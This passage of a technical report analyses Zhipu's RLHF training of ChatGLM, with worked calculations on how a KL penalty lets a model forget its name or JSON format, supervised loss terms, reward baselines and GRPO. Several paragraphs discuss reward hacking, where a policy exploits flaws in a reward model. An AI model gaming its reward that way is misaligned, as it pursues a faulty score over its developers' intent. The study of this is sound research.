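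The near-tie between the two short sentences wouldn't do much harm by itself. If two answers have the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty leaves their probabilities the same as in the SFT model. The penalty fails when the wrong answer has another feature that raises its score, like the extra length in the third sentence. For JSON, that feature could be a friendly opening line.

#### A worked example

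The following calculation is an illustration. Zhipu published none of these numbers, and a real model has far more than two possible answers.

Suppose "who are you?" is one of the RLHF prompts and has two possible answers. The SFT model says "ChatGLM" with probability 0.98 and gives the generic answer with probability 0.02. The reward model scores the generic answer 0.5 higher, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1. (Subtracting a reference score, as Zhipu did, changes both rewards equally and leaves the gap at 0.5.)

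With $p$ for the final probability of "ChatGLM", the formula for the best policy that underlies DPO gives the odds

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.98}{0.02}\times e^{-0.5/0.1} = 49 \times 0.0067 = 0.33$$

and so $p = 0.33/1.33$, or about 25%. A reward gap of half a point has turned a model that almost always gives its name into one that usually doesn't, with the KL penalty working exactly as designed. The shift adds 0.37 to the average reward and costs only 0.24 in penalty.

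Raising $\beta$ can prevent the regression, but it holds back improvements just as much, because the penalty contains no information about which answers are right. Keeping "ChatGLM" at 95% requires raising $\beta$ to 0.53. Suppose that on another prompt, the SFT model gives a better answer only 2% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores that answer 0.5 higher. Training would raise the answer's probability to 75% with $\beta$ at 0.1, but only to 5% with $\beta$ at 0.53.

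This kind of regression is also hard to notice from the KL divergence during training. In the example, the divergence on "who are you?" is 2.4. If one RLHF prompt in a thousand asks that question, the average over all prompts goes up by 0.0024. Lambert notes that developers watch this average because a very large value usually points to a bug, but they would not notice an increase of 0.0024.

JSON can break in an even less visible way. If a reply has 40 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.999, the whole reply is valid 96% of the time. At 0.99 per token, that falls to 67%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL penalty for this change is about 0.05, so invalid replies would need to score only about 0.2 higher than valid ones to offset the penalty.

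Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large errors are relatively common, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and still be no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, in which case the penalty can work as intended. This is reassuring about overall usefulness, but a model can become much more useful overall and still forget its own name, which was the problem with ChatGLM.

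Zhipu's sampling settings make the worked example less likely to have happened in quite this way. Hou and colleagues generated answers with top-p set to 0.9, so the model drew only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.9. They say this applied "at inference time", and it isn't clear whether that includes the sampling inside PPO. If it does, a model that assigns "ChatGLM" a probability of 0.98 would never have produced the generic answer, and PPO can't reward an answer that never appears. Something else would first have to lower the name's probability below 0.9. Spillover from other prompts could do that, and the reward gap would then lower it further, so both of Zhipu's causes could be right.

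### What next-token prediction changes

Zhipu's remedy was to keep the KL penalty and add a supervised term. In Hou and colleagues' notation, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the preference loss, which falls as the reward of the policy's own answers rises. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r - \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_S}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_S$ is a small set of prompts with answers that people wrote or annotated for particular tasks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much those answers count. Hou and colleagues call it $\beta$, but this report uses $\lambda$ to avoid confusion with the KL weight.

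One training step then goes roughly as follows:

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of RLHF prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the reference rewards and the KL penalty.
3. PPO turns the results into a preference loss.
4. The program takes some pairs from $\mathcal{D}_S$ and computes how much probability the policy gives to each token of the written answers.
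5. It adds the two losses and updates the parameters to reduce the sum.

The written answers need no sampling or reward score, so they add little time compared with PPO's slow generation phase. The second half of the training step is ordinary SFT, except that it happens during RLHF instead of before it, so the model keeps training on the old skill while it learns to earn a higher reward.

In the worked example, suppose that $\mathcal{D}_S$ contains "who are you?" with the answer "ChatGLM". Setting the generic answer's reward to 0 and that of "ChatGLM" to −0.5, training now maximizes

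$$J(p) = -0.5\,p - 0.1\left[p\log\frac{p}{0.98} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.02}\right] + \lambda\log p$$

The first part is the average reward, the second is the KL penalty, and the third is the supervised term. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero, which gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log 49 - 5 + \frac{\lambda}{0.1\,p}$$

$p$ has no neat formula, but it's easy to find by trial. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two sides meet at about $p = 0.62$, where the left is 0.49 and the right is 0.50. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they meet at about $p = 0.98$.

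The table compares these results with the effect of a larger KL weight. The last column is for the other prompt, where the better answer started at 2%, assuming that this prompt is not in $\mathcal{D}_S$ and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the other.

| KL weight | Supervised weight | Final probability of "ChatGLM" | Final probability of the better answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
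| 0.1 | 0.1 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.53 | 0 | 95% | 5% |

The main argument for the next-token-prediction loss is that it lets the developers protect particular answers while leaving the model free to improve on everything else.

The weight of 0.5 works so well because it matches the reward gap. Keeping the probability of "ChatGLM" at its original 98% takes a weight of $0.5\times0.98 = 0.49$, and a bigger gap would need a proportionally bigger weight. A developer who doesn't know the gap would have to find the weight by experiment. Partial protection can still be enough, because a product that always gives the most likely answer would say "ChatGLM" every time if its probability were 62%, but never if it were 25%.

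#### Why the gradient differs

The gradient shows why the term does something that the KL penalty can't. Let $z$ be the log-odds of "ChatGLM", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $z_0$ its value in the SFT model. The force on $z$ during training is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\big[-0.5 - 0.1(z - z_0)\big] + \lambda(1-p)$$

The reward and the KL penalty both carry the factor $p(1-p)$ because they depend on answers that the policy itself samples. If the model rarely produces "ChatGLM", neither can have much effect. At $p = 0.01$, the penalty pulls the model back toward the name with a force of 0.008. The supervised term, with a weight of 0.1, pulls with a force of 0.099, about twelve times as strong. It doesn't depend on the model sampling the right answer, because the answer is already in the data.

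When the name's probability is still 98%, the supervised force is only 0.002, less than the reward's opposing force of 0.01, so the probability starts to fall. The supervised force grows as the probability falls, and the two forces balance at 62%.

Lambert describes the same contrast as two directions of KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the policy's answers, so it penalizes the policy for giving answers that the reference model wouldn't give. The SFT loss averages over the written answers, so it penalizes the policy for failing to give them. In the example, dropping "ChatGLM" altogether raises the KL penalty by at most 0.39, which is less than the reward gap of 0.5. The SFT loss, however, goes to infinity as the probability of the written answer goes to zero.

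Hou and colleagues also hoped that next-token prediction would capture finer details than the reward model. The reward model gives one score to a whole reply, and a missing bracket may barely change that score. If the probability of the closing bracket drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the supervised loss for that pair rises by 0.68, however good the rest of the reply is. This loss also discourages a friendly opening line, because the written answer starts with a bracket and giving probability to any other first token raises the loss.

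The next-token-prediction loss measures how likely the policy is to reproduce one particular answer, not whether the policy's own answer is valid. It gives no credit for correct JSON with the fields in a different order. It also predicts each token of a reply from preceding human text, so it doesn't train the policy to recover from its own mistakes.

### What the supervised term cannot protect

The clearest limit of the next-token-prediction loss is that it directly constrains the model only in situations its data covers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a small model that learns to find paths through a network. After ideal supervised training, the model's probability for each next step equals how often that step occurred in the data. If a situation never occurred in the data, the model can give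 any output and still be optimal. Likewise, a supervised set of identity questions and JSON requests would not directly constrain the model's knowledge of classical Chinese, which is roughly where the 6B model's largest drop was.

A language model generalizes from its examples. A few dozen versions of "who are you?" would probably protect the answers to hundreds of others, since the answer hardly changes, much as ten refusals were enough in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. JSON is harder to protect because each request can ask for different fields and nesting, and examples with only short, flat objects might not help much with long ones.

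A model can also generalize too far from its demonstrations. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified theoretical model, supervised training leaves only the strategies best supported by the demonstrations, even on related prompts outside the data. If every JSON demonstration is a bare object, a user who asks for JSON with an explanation may get only the JSON. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on 40,000 mathematics demonstrations, it got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. A light supervised term is the same kind of training, but it should do much less damage, because they used full fine-tuning at a learning rate 50 times that of Zhipu's PPO.

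A small set also carries a risk of overfitting. Suppose it has 500 pairs, each step uses 32 of them, and training runs for 700 steps, which is within the range Zhipu reports for PPO. The model would go through each pair about 45 times and might memorize the written answers. The supervised loss would then be very low, but the model might still fail on new JSON requests as often as before. Only a test on prompts outside the set could detect this.

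The supervised term can also work against the reward even when the reward is right. If a written answer is clumsy and the reward model correctly scores a better one 0.5 higher, a weight of 0.5 will keep the clumsy answer's probability at 98%, as it did for "ChatGLM". Zhipu adopted RLHF partly to rely less on written answers, so it would be odd to anchor the model to them everywhere.

That is a good reason to keep the set narrow. The developers can be confident that a written answer is right when it gives the product's name, which is a fact they know, or JSON, which a program can check, but not when it is a poem. Other developers have used broader data. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in general pretraining text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning data because the original pretraining data was unavailable.

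### What Zhipu left out

Hou and colleagues list the supervised term among the main lessons of their project and write that it can reduce the shift in capabilities. They give no numbers for this and report no comparison run without the term. Their account is still useful evidence, since they ran the product and presumably saw whether the complaints stopped, but it can't show how large the effect was or whether the term had side effects.

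ChatGLM-RLHF doesn't give the size of the dataset used for the next-token-prediction loss or list the tasks in it. The paper calls it SFT data in the introduction and later describes it as a small amount of human-annotated data for particular tasks. It could be both, if Zhipu picked the pairs from the original SFT data. But if Zhipu wrote new pairs after noticing the failures, the loss would be teaching the model more about JSON than it had learned in SFT, and a lower failure rate would not by itself show that the loss preserved an old ability.

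The weight $\lambda$ is missing too, but knowing it wouldn't be enough to reproduce the method. The loss is a sum over pairs, so its effect on a prompt also depends on how often that prompt appears in each set. If identity questions make up one in a thousand RLHF prompts but one in twenty supervised pairs, and each step uses equal numbers of both, the term has 50 times its nominal influence on those questions. A weight of 0.01 would then act like the 0.5 in the example.

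It is also unclear whether Zhipu used the next-token-prediction loss with DPO. Hou and colleagues write the DPO loss as $\mathcal{L}_r$, the same symbol they use for the PPO loss, so it could go directly into the combined formula, but they don't say that they did this.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Zhipu could have checked parts of its diagnosis without any training. It could have searched the RLHF prompts for identity questions and JSON requests. It could also have given the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in the name or a missing bracket, and compared the scores. If "ChatGLM" consistently scored higher than "an AI assistant", a direct preference for the generic name would not be the explanation.

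Showing what actually causes the loss takes three training runs from the same SFT model, with the same KL weight and no supervised term. The first leaves out all identity questions and JSON requests. The second includes several hundred of them, exempt from Zhipu's filter, and scores the answers with the usual reward model. The third includes the same prompts but scores their answers with a short program, which gives 1 point for the right name or valid JSON and 0 otherwise. Each model then answers 1,000 new prompts of each kind. The two explanations predict different failure rates:

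| Training run | If missing prompts are the cause | If reward errors are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Without these prompts | High | Low |
| With them, scored by the reward model | Low | High |
| With them, scored by the program | Low | Low |

High failure rates in both of the first two runs would mean that either cause alone can do damage. If the third run also failed, Zhipu would need a different explanation, such as interference from training on everything else. The name and the JSON need separate failure counts, because they may have broken for different reasons. It would be sensible to use the 6B model, which needs less compute, and to repeat each run with several random seeds. Adding the supervised term to the first run, with the test prompts kept out of $\mathcal{D}_S$, would also supply the missing ablation.

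## Controlling the variance of the reward

Besides adding the supervised term, Zhipu changed the reward that PPO maximizes. The main change was subtracting a baseline score, which Hou and colleagues report made training substantially more stable. Zhipu also adjusted the reward model's training and filtered the prompts for PPO.

The trouble starts with the absolute level of the scores, which the reward model's loss leaves open. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if

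$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \delta(x)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions have the same loss, so $\delta(x)$ can drift while the reward model trains and end up at different values for different prompts.

Hou and colleagues found that the distribution of scores was volatile during training and that the finished reward model gave very different scores to different tasks. They attribute this variation to the style and length of answers and to how well the reward model can tell answers apart. A good mathematics answer could therefore score −1 while a poor poem scored 4.

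### Noise between prompts, signal within them

The total variance of the scores is the sum of two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big]$$

The variance between prompts measures how much the average score changes from one prompt to another. The variance within prompts measures how much the answers to the same prompt differ in score.

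Suppose two answers to a writing prompt score 4 and 5, and two answers to a mathematics prompt score −2 and −1. The overall average is 1.5, and the total variance is 9.25. The two prompts have averages of 4.5 and −1.5, so the variance between prompts is 9. Each score is 0.5 from its prompt's average, so the variance within prompts is 0.25.

Only the variance of 0.25 between answers to the same prompt is useful for training the policy, because the policy affects the answers but not the prompts. The other 97% of the variance comes from some prompts being easier than others, and is noise.

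A common fix is to normalize the scores by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the overall standard deviation. In this example, the writing answers get 0.82 and 1.15, and the mathematics answers get −1.15 and −0.82. Both writing answers still look good, both mathematics answers still look bad, and the gap between the answers to each prompt has shrunk from 1 to 0.33. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into a related problem in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* when they divided rewards by a running standard deviation. It kept growing during training, so the rewards shrank and the policy learned poorly.

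### The score penalty

Zhipu's first measure was an extra term in the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REG}} = r_\phi(x,y_w)^2 + r_\phi(x,y_l)^2$$

If $m$ is the midpoint of the two scores and $d$ is the gap between them, the penalty equals $2m^2 + d^2/2$. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but changes the $2m^2$ term. Scores of 11 and 9 have the same pairwise loss as scores of 1 and −1, but their penalty is 202 instead of 2, so training moves the scores toward zero.

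The $d^2$ part also shrinks the gap. If annotators always agree about a pair, the pairwise loss alone would widen the gap without limit. With a weight of 0.01 on the penalty, the combined loss is lowest at a gap of 3.4. With a weight of 1, it is lowest at 0.40, where the reward model in effect gives the better answer only a 60% chance of winning. Hou and colleagues write the penalty without a weight and don't say how they combined it with the pairwise loss. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which equals $4m^2$ and so does not affect the gap.

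Smaller gaps matter because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. In the earlier example, the generic answer to "who are you?" scored 0.5 higher than "ChatGLM". Halving that gap would keep the probability of the name at 80% instead of 25%, but halving the gap on the other prompt would raise the better answer to only 20% instead of 75%. Shrinking the gaps may therefore have reduced forgetting a little, but only by weakening preference training as a whole.

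The penalty is also a weak defense against reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested an L2 penalty in reward-model training, probably similar to Zhipu's, on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. After PPO with a very low KL weight of 0.005, the policy won none of its comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an English test of instruction following. Plain PPO won 0.4%. But Zhipu introduced its penalty to steady the reward model's training and didn't claim that it would prevent reward hacking.

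### Length balancing

Length is one of the features that can shift scores for reasons unrelated to quality. Zhipu therefore grouped pairs of answers with similar differences in length into what it called "buckets", and balanced the longer answers' wins and losses within each bucket.

An example with invented numbers shows why the buckets are needed. Suppose the longer answer won 550 of 1,000 pairs with a small difference in length and 750 of 1,000 pairs with a large one. If Zhipu balanced the whole set by randomly discarding 600 pairs that the longer answer won, the totals would be even, but much longer answers would still win 62% of their comparisons, and the reward model could learn to favor them. Balancing each bucket separately would keep 450 wins and 450 losses for small differences and 250 of each for large ones, so the length difference alone would no longer predict the winner.

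Hou and colleagues note that finer buckets remove more of the bias. But finer buckets also contain fewer pairs, and balancing by discarding data, as in this example, loses 600 of the 2,000 comparisons. Balancing can also remove a real preference, because a longer answer sometimes wins for being more complete. And if longer answers win in writing and lose in mathematics, the reward model could still learn a length bias for each task even when the buckets are balanced overall.

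This is the only one of the four measures intended to correct which answer scores higher. Hou and colleagues say it didn't remove the whole bias, and RLHF still made the 32B model's answers longer. Fu and colleagues got worse results with ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality score. Their policy's answers became about four times as long as the SFT model's, compared with a little over twice as long under plain PPO.

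### Removing prompts whose answers score alike

Zhipu's third measure was to drop prompts whose sampled answers varied in score by less than a set margin. Hou and colleagues do not report the margin or the number of answers sampled per prompt.

Unlike the other changes, this filter is meant to keep the variance of scores within each prompt high. If a policy has two possible answers to a prompt, and the better one has probability $p$ and scores $\Delta$ higher, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the log-odds of the better answer is $p(1-p)\Delta$. Both approach zero when the scores are nearly equal or the policy almost always gives the same answer.

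Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

so if the average variance within prompts is eight times smaller, this lower limit on the time doubles. The accuracy of the reward model doesn't appear in the formula. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still teach very slowly if it gives all likely answers almost the same score.

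Their experiments support this. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models and used a stronger one to stand in for true human preferences. One of the rewards ranked every pair correctly, but they had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. It raised the true reward much more slowly than a reward model with a variance of 0.630 and an accuracy of 66% on the policy's own answers. Variance within prompts correlated at 0.98 with the growth of the training reward and at 0.83 with the growth of the true reward, though only across a handful of reward models. This may partly explain how Zhipu's 32B reward model could guide training with an accuracy of only 65%, which Hou and colleagues thought deserved further study.

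High reward variance speeds up training but does nothing to ensure that training moves the model in the right direction. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward can level off and even fall if training against an imperfect reward model continues long enough.

#### A side effect on fixed answers

Identity questions probably often failed this filter, although Hou and colleagues don't list what they dropped. If the SFT model gives its name 98% of the time, eight sampled answers would all contain it with probability $0.98^8$, or 85%. If their scores differed only because of small changes in wording, the variance would probably fall below the margin. A request to extract a city and a date as JSON is similar, since most good answers are nearly identical.

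Such prompts provide little reward signal, but they could still help keep the model from drifting. If training on other prompts has lowered the probability of "ChatGLM" to 75%, a KL weight of 0.1 would produce a gradient of 0.05 toward raising the log-odds of the name. This happens only if the question is in the RLHF set, so the filter could widen the coverage gap between SFT and RLHF. Keeping the question would help only if the reward model scored the name and the generic answer about equally. If it scored the generic answer 0.5 higher, the reward would produce a gradient of 0.09 in the opposite direction.

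Zhipu ran the filter before PPO, but the reward variance within a prompt depends on the current policy, as Razin and colleagues emphasize. A prompt removed because it had one fixed answer at the start can have several competing answers 500 iterations later.

### Subtracting the reference reward

The reference reward was Zhipu's answer to the remaining variation between prompts. Before training, Zhipu generated one answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$, to each prompt. During PPO, it subtracted this answer's score from the score of each new answer:

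$$r(x,y_g) = r_\phi(x,y_g) - r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_g\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_g\mid x)}$$

The policy now earns a positive reward for scoring higher than the reference, whatever the task. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because the reward, like the training, depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

Suppose the references in the example score 4 for writing and −2 for mathematics. The centered scores are then 0 and 1 on both prompts, and the total variance falls from 9.25 to 0.25. But the writing reference could just as well have scored 5. The centered scores would then be −1 and 0 for writing and 0 and 1 for mathematics, with a variance of 0.5. A single reference removes nearly all of the variance between prompts but adds a little because its own score is partly random.

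Averaging several references reduces that luck. If the variance within prompts is $v$ and each reference is a random answer from the same policy, the total variance over many prompts is about

$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

with $k$ references per prompt. For $v = 0.25$, this is 0.50 with one reference, 0.33 with three and 0.30 with five.

#### What subtraction leaves unchanged

Subtracting a constant from every score for a prompt makes training less noisy without changing its objective. Suppose a policy gives each of the two answers to the writing prompt with probability 0.5. Training on one sampled answer pushes the log-odds of the better answer by the reward times 0.5 if the better answer was sampled, and by the reward times −0.5 if the worse one was.

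| Score subtracted | Push after sampling the better answer | Push after sampling the worse answer | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | −2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The average push is the same in every row. Without a baseline, however, sampling the worse answer makes it more likely, because its score of 4 is positive. This mistake averages out, but slowly. Estimating the average push with a standard error of 10% would take 8,100 samples without a baseline and 100 with a reference score of 4.

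The general proof takes one line. For any baseline $b(x)$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Zhipu's reference meets the condition, since it existed before the new answer.

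Subtracting $b(x)$ doesn't change the best policy under the KL penalty either. That policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, and the subtraction multiplies this expression by the same factor, $\exp(-b(x)/\beta)$, for every answer, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) also notes that shifting the reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the resulting policy the same.

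The reference reward therefore cannot correct a wrong preference in the reward model, such as scoring "an AI assistant" above "ChatGLM". Correcting that requires a better reward model or another term in the loss.

The reference reward can still reduce forgetting by making training steadier. Random pushes change the shared parameters without improving any answer, and those changes can affect answers to prompts outside the RLHF set. In the table, the random part of each push is nine times as large without a reference as with one. It is unknown how much of ChatGLM's forgetting came from this noise, and Hou and colleagues report no comparison of failure rates with and without the reference reward.

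Shen and colleagues use nearly the same method as Zhipu, but they subtract the average score of several SFT answers and claim more benefits. They argue that the method also gives less weight to prompts where the reward model is uncertain or the task is too hard. However, their theorem is about the expected size of the centered reward, and subtracting the average doesn't change the policy's expected gradient. If these benefits are real, they must come from another part of the training, such as the factor by which they rescale the centered reward.

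### The overlap with the critic

PPO already has a critic network to account for differences in reward between prompts. Each update depends on the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the critic's estimate. A perfect critic would estimate 4.5 for the writing prompt and −1.5 for the mathematics prompt, leaving advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 on each, so a reference would have no variation between prompts left to remove.

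The critic has to learn these estimates first. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates under two equivalent reward functions if the critic starts from the same values for both. The advantages match only if the critic's estimates differ by exactly $\delta(x)$, and at the start they are identical. If the critic initially estimates zero for everything, the four advantages in the example begin at 4, 5, −2 and −1. Subtracting references of 4 and −2 makes them begin at 0 and 1 on both prompts.

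The reference reward helps most early in training and can hurt later. The critic sees the prompt but not the reference answer, so on a new prompt it can't predict whether the reference scored 4 or 5. With an otherwise perfect critic, a single random reference would raise the variance of the advantages from 0.25 to about 0.5. Zhipu accepted this small, lasting error to remove a large one that training the critic would otherwise have had to correct, which is a reasonable choice over 600 to 800 iterations.

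### The ablation at 32B

Hou and colleagues trained the 32B model with PPO twice, with and without the reference reward, using the same hyperparameters. The reward improved similarly in both runs. With the reference, the reward started near zero, and they write that this helped stabilize training, as the training loss also showed.

The reward starts near zero by construction, because the policy's first answers and the references come from almost the same distribution and so score about equally on average. A critic that starts out predicting small values would also have a smaller loss, even if the policy learned no better. The run without the reference gained about as much reward, so it evidently didn't collapse. The ablation shows that PPO worked with the reference reward and no other normalization, but it gives little evidence that PPO needed the reference reward.

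The KL divergence result matters more for forgetting, but the paper contradicts itself about it. Hou and colleagues write that, "as expected", the estimated KL rose much less in the run without the reference reward, so that run drifted less from the SFT model. Their own argument suggests that KL would rise more without the reference reward.

If the sentence is correct as written, the reference reward produced about the same improvement with more drift, which would be a reason to avoid it. If they left out a word and meant the run with the reference, the result supports their argument. The words "as expected" and their recommendation of the method make a slip more likely. They report no KL values in the text, so only the plotted curves in the paper could show which reading is correct.

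Even if the labels are correct, the cause of the difference in KL would be unclear. Shen and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline, without otherwise scaling the reward, had an effect comparable to lowering the learning rate. With the same learning rate in both of Zhipu's runs, the difference could come from smaller updates. Zhipu's paper also describes only one run of each kind, so the difference could be partly chance.

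### Evidence on the number of references

Shen and colleagues ran the closest outside test of Zhipu's method. They trained Llama 7B with one, three or five reference answers per prompt and compared the results with plain PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge and people deciding when it was inconsistent or declared a tie. On helpfulness prompts, their margin over PPO was 2.9 percentage points with one reference, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness prompts, it was 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7. With about 100 prompts of each kind, the standard errors are 7 to 9 points, so the results at best suggest that more references help. They also tested summarization, but some of the margins they report there don't match their win and loss rates.

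Zhipu concludes that noise canceled out the benefit of using a single reference response on some tasks, which fits the arithmetic above. Averaging the rewards of three references would have cut the added variance to a third, and Zhipu could have generated them before training, outside the slow PPO loop.

Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that one reference worked about as well as ten. However, they pass the centered score through the logistic function, which gives the baseline another effect. Without centering, scores of 4 and 5 become 0.98 and 0.99, which are almost the same. With a reference score of 4, they become 0.50 and 0.73, and with a reference score of 5, they become 0.27 and 0.50. The gap is 0.23 in both cases, so which reference score is drawn matters less than having one at all. Unlike subtracting a constant, this method also changes the best policy. Its success isn't evidence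 that plain subtraction would work as well with one reference.

### Baselines from fresh answers

A stored reference also goes out of date as the policy improves. If the policy has improved by 3 points on writing and hardly at all on mathematics, its writing answers will beat their references by much more than its mathematics answers will, so the reward again varies between prompts. Other methods avoid this by comparing several answers from the current policy.

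Wu and colleagues sample two answers per prompt and use the difference in their scores to make one more likely and the other less likely. Any constant added to both scores for a prompt cancels exactly in every update, so their pairwise PPO needs no critic. Zhipu's method also uses the difference between two scores, but it updates the policy only on the new answer and keeps the critic.

Pairwise PPO gives some support to the idea that relative rewards limit drift. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, it achieved higher rewards than PPO at the same KL divergence, with both a 1B and a 6B model. GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's 57% of the time. But Wu and colleagues changed the baseline, the critic and the way PPO limits its updates together, so their results don't isolate the effect Zhipu wanted.

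A leave-one-out baseline extends the idea to a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The signal for each answer is its score minus the average score of the others:

$$r_i - \frac{(r_1+\dots+r_G)-r_i}{G-1}$$

GRPO, which Zhipu later used for GLM-5, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\varepsilon}$$

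Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the group's average without dividing is nearly the same as using a leave-one-out average, since it only multiplies the leave-one-out signal by $(G-1)/G$. The division makes a larger difference, as the table shows for two answers.

| Method | Baseline | Signal for scores 4 and 5 | Signal for scores 4.00 and 4.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
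| PPO, critic still at zero | None | 4 and 5 | 4.00 and 4.01 |
| Zhipu's reference reward | A stored answer that scored 4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.01 |
| Pairwise PPO or leave-one-out | The other answer | −1 and 1 | −0.01 and 0.01 |
| GRPO | The group's average, then division | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

GRPO gives a reward difference of 0.01 the same weight as a difference of 1, which changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Adding a constant to every reward still has no effect. Suppose four of five sampled answers say "ChatGLM" and the fifth, generic answer scores 0.01 higher. GRPO gives the generic answer a signal of 2 and the others −0.5, just as it would if the gap were 0.5. A tiny arbitrary preference in the reward model could therefore do more damage to a fixed answer under GRPO than under Zhipu's method, and filtering out prompts with nearly equal scores would be more valuable.

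Group baselines also make the stored reference unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly notes that regularization methods other than the KL penalty often stabilize one generation of models and then disappear in the next.

Some evidence suggests that the critic itself is a source of instability. Fu and colleagues found that their reward shaping helped PPO a great deal but GRPO much less, and they attribute the difference to GRPO having no critic to destabilize. Even so, when GRPO trained Llama 3.1-8B on unshaped rewards, the model's win rate against the SFT model fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward kept rising. A steadier baseline could explain why PPO lowered GLM4-9B's MMLU score and GRPO didn't, but the two algorithms also scale the reward differently, and final scores alone can't separate these causes.

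## DPO and mathematics in ChatGLM

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't make a reward model better at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. In April 2024, the same month as the RLHF paper, a group at Zhipu and Tsinghua that included some of the same authors published *ChatGLM-Math* (Xu, Liu et al., 2024), a method for training ChatGLM on mathematics in which a separate model checks the solutions. They argue that RLHF improves a model's writing but often neglects the accuracy and logic that mathematics requires, which can impose an alignment tax on mathematical reasoning.

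### The evidence from DeepSeek

DeepSeek-67B-Chat, another company's model, is cited as an example of the alignment tax. After DPO, its average on GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) fell from 58.3% to 57.7%, while its AlignBench language score rose from 7.11 to 7.60.

The mathematics score fell by about one standard error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and MATH has 5,000, so Wang's rule gives a standard error of roughly 0.6 points for the difference between the two averages.

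AlignBench doesn't show a general loss of reasoning in the same model either. Hou and colleagues report that DeepSeek's mathematics score rose from 5.71 to 6.13 after DPO, while its logic score fell from 5.79 to 5.41. The average of the two barely moved, from 5.75 to 5.77. (The other six categories in their table average out to the two language scores above, apart from rounding, so the "language" score evidently leaves out mathematics and logic.)

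Xu and colleagues also give an example of the opposite problem, in which the decline is much larger. InternLM2-Chat-20B averaged 57.2% on the two mathematics tests and scored 7.68 in language. A version specialized in mathematics averaged 60.2% but scored only 6.53 in language. Zhipu wanted to improve ChatGLM's mathematics without weakening its language ability in this way.

### A critic that sees the reference answer

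Zhipu's solution starts with a critic called Math-Critique. It receives a question, a reference answer and a model's solution, writes a short assessment, and then gives a score from 1 to 10. The scores correspond to four grades:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Entirely wrong |
| 3–5 | Partly correct method, wrong result |
| 6–8 | Correct result, partly flawed method |
| 9–10 | Entirely correct |

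Zhipu's general reward model had to judge a solution without knowing the right result. Checking against a reference is a much easier job.

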